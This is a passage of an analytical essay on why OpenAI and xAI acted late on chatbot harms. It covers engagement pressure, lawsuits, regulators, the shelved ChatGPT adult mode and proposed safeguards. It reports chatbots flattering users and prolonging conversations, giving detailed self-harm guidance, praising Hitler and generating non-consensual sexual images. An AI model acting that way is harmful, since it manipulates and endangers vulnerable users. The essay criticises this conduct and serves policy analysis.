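Visibility also helps explain why xAI reacted to the Nazi posts within hours, since anyone on X could read them. It doesn't explain the delay over the images, because a post on X about Grok undressing women in images got more than 27 million views in June 2025, and xAI made the feature easier to use six months later.

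### Pressure to keep people chatting

By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told the Times that users in the trial liked HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI has said that it overrode its testers because users liked the update. The employees' account of daily returns suggests that it also had a commercial reason.

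Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and counts returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI has also promised in its Model Spec not to optimise answers for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. People do return to useful products, but a return rate counts those who find ChatGPT useful together with those who can't stop using it.

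The Raines claim that OpenAI rewrote its suicide rules to keep users talking. The Times account makes that motive more plausible but doesn't prove the claim, because it describes how the company chose a model update in April 2025, and the instruction to stay in the conversation dates from May 2024 or earlier.

With GPT-5, OpenAI accepted some loss of appeal for the sake of safety, then quickly looked for ways to regain it. The model was safer, but some users found it cold. By October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was warning staff that the new version wasn't connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

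The case against xAI is stronger. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", and xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material as part of a push for popularity. It instructed one of its companion characters to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three people. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. The scandal seems to have brought Grok users. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January 2026 were 72% higher than in the same part of December, so xAI could not be relied on to lose business over the scandal.

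### Lawsuits and regulators

Some of the tightening closely coincided with legal pressure. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI cited regulators' questions when it announced its ban. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, two days before X's technical restrictions (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation the same week, and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

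X blocked the images only where they were illegal, so the law determined how far it tightened. OpenAI also acknowledges this kind of pressure in its Model Spec, which lists keeping the company's "license to operate" as one of three goals. But pressure from regulators can't explain the fastest reversals, because OpenAI edited its prompt and xAI switched Grok off before any authority had time to act.

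I think the public visibility of the harm best explains when the companies acted, and their desire for more users best explains why earlier warnings had so little effect. Legal pressure mattered most for changes that were expensive or unpopular. This ranking is tentative because nobody outside the companies has seen the full discussions behind these decisions.

### The relaxation of October 2025

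On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious issues and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (quoted in Romero, 2025, *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT*). Users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December.

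Altman's timing drew criticism. He posted less than 24 hours after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter California bill on children's chatbots, as the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) points out. The post also came 11 days after OpenAI retrained its default model to respond better to distress, and about two weeks before the company published results.

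Those results didn't satisfy Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI. According to Deepfake Watch, he objected that the company had reported how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning without giving the rates for earlier months. Without those rates, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the problem was shrinking. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested OpenAI's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

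Altman replied that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that OpenAI was not loosening its protections around mental health. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and would still put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, adds that the February 2025 Model Spec already allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. Altman's argument is reasonable for adults who are well, and OpenAI shouldn't need a medical reason to let them read erotica. But OpenAI couldn't reliably tell which users were adults, or which were well.

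Those problems helped stop the plan. OpenAI postponed the adult mode from December to early 2026, then shelved it in March with no new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In internal tests, age prediction was wrong for about one user in ten. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors saw little profit in the idea. An OpenAI executive who led product policy, and who had criticised the plan, had also left in circumstances that TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* describes as disputed. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment.

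In this case, OpenAI decided to keep a limit before its removal could hurt anyone. But the earlier harm probably influenced the decision, since in the same week the company told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among its main business risks.

OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o after replacing it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users had protested that they had lost a friend or a partner, and almost 6,000 people had signed a petition to keep it. OpenAI later began sending sensitive conversations to newer models, which some of the same users resented because the company hadn't asked them. This was a sensible compromise, since people kept the personality they liked except in the conversations where GPT-4o was least safe.

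OpenAI told developers that their access to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o would end on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month, about ten months after Adam Raine's death.

### Setting limits beforehand

**Tests before release.** OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. On 15 April, nine days before the flattering update began to roll out, OpenAI also dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before releasing a model, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A test for mass manipulation might not have caught the flattery, however. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and for conversations with many turns. These tests find problems, but they protect users only if a bad result can stop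 a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse than its predecessor when a simulated user talked about self-harm. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler also questions whether passing a sycophancy test would show that the behaviour had gone.

**Staged release.** OpenAI already tries new versions on some users first. A stricter version would set the result that triggers a reversal in advance, such as a 20% rise in messages flagged for self-harm per user. Without a number, the people who want to launch can explain away a bad sign, as they did with the testers' doubts about HH. This rule would have little effect on a change like the one that restored Grok's old instructions, unless xAI also staged updates to the software around its model.

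**Public logs of changes.** OpenAI argues that published rules restrain a company because it must make every change explicit. So far, the prompts and rules that xAI and OpenAI publish have mostly helped people assign blame afterwards. The Raines, for example, built much of their amended complaint on dated versions of the Model Spec. That gives companies a reason to publish less, so a public log is more dependable if the law requires it.

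Journalists have done much of the incident reporting. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. From July 2027 California will require yearly reports from companion chatbot operators, but these would come too slowly for an update that lasts four days. Monthly rates of flagged conversations, counted the same way each time, would have addressed Adler's objection and might have revealed a change in behaviour while OpenAI could still reverse it.

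In California, Adam's Law will require companies to assess risks before they release chatbots to children, but the requirement hasn't taken effect yet. In Britain, the Online Safety Act treats Grok images that users share on X the same as any other post. As the law firm Katten explains, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only with its user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't make pornography. The Act therefore wouldn't apply if such a companion chatbot discussed suicide with a lonely user.

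Enforcement is slow even where the law applies. Ofcom must let a company respond before and after a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. By then X had introduced new restrictions on Grok and changed its systems to keep pornography from minors and unverified users. But Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented. In September Ofcom gave technology companies only weeks to add measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

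American legislators have less power to restrict what chatbots say. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that a broad limit on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would violate the constitution, according to The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025). He thought a company might still be liable if its chatbot defamed somebody. So a US law could probably have restricted Grok's images but not most of its praise of Hitler.

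### How much evidence to wait for

Waiting for evidence is often reasonable, because most warnings inside a large company turn out to be wrong or minor, and acting on all of them would make its chatbot useless to the people it helps. A company can also overreact to a vivid case. After a teenager's death, it may be tempted to cut off every conversation about suicide, even though most people in those conversations need an answer and some have nobody else to ask.

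How much evidence a company should demand before acting on a warning depends on how much harm would result if the warning were false, as in the formula for when a chatbot should intervene. Taking GPT-4o away would upset people attached to it, so OpenAI had some reason to hesitate. Delaying the image button on X would have done xAI very little harm, and the August letter was more than enough reason to delay it. OpenAI's break reminder needed even less evidence. The colleagues who called the study weak may have been right, but if its findings were wrong, some users would just have had to dismiss an unnecessary pop-up.
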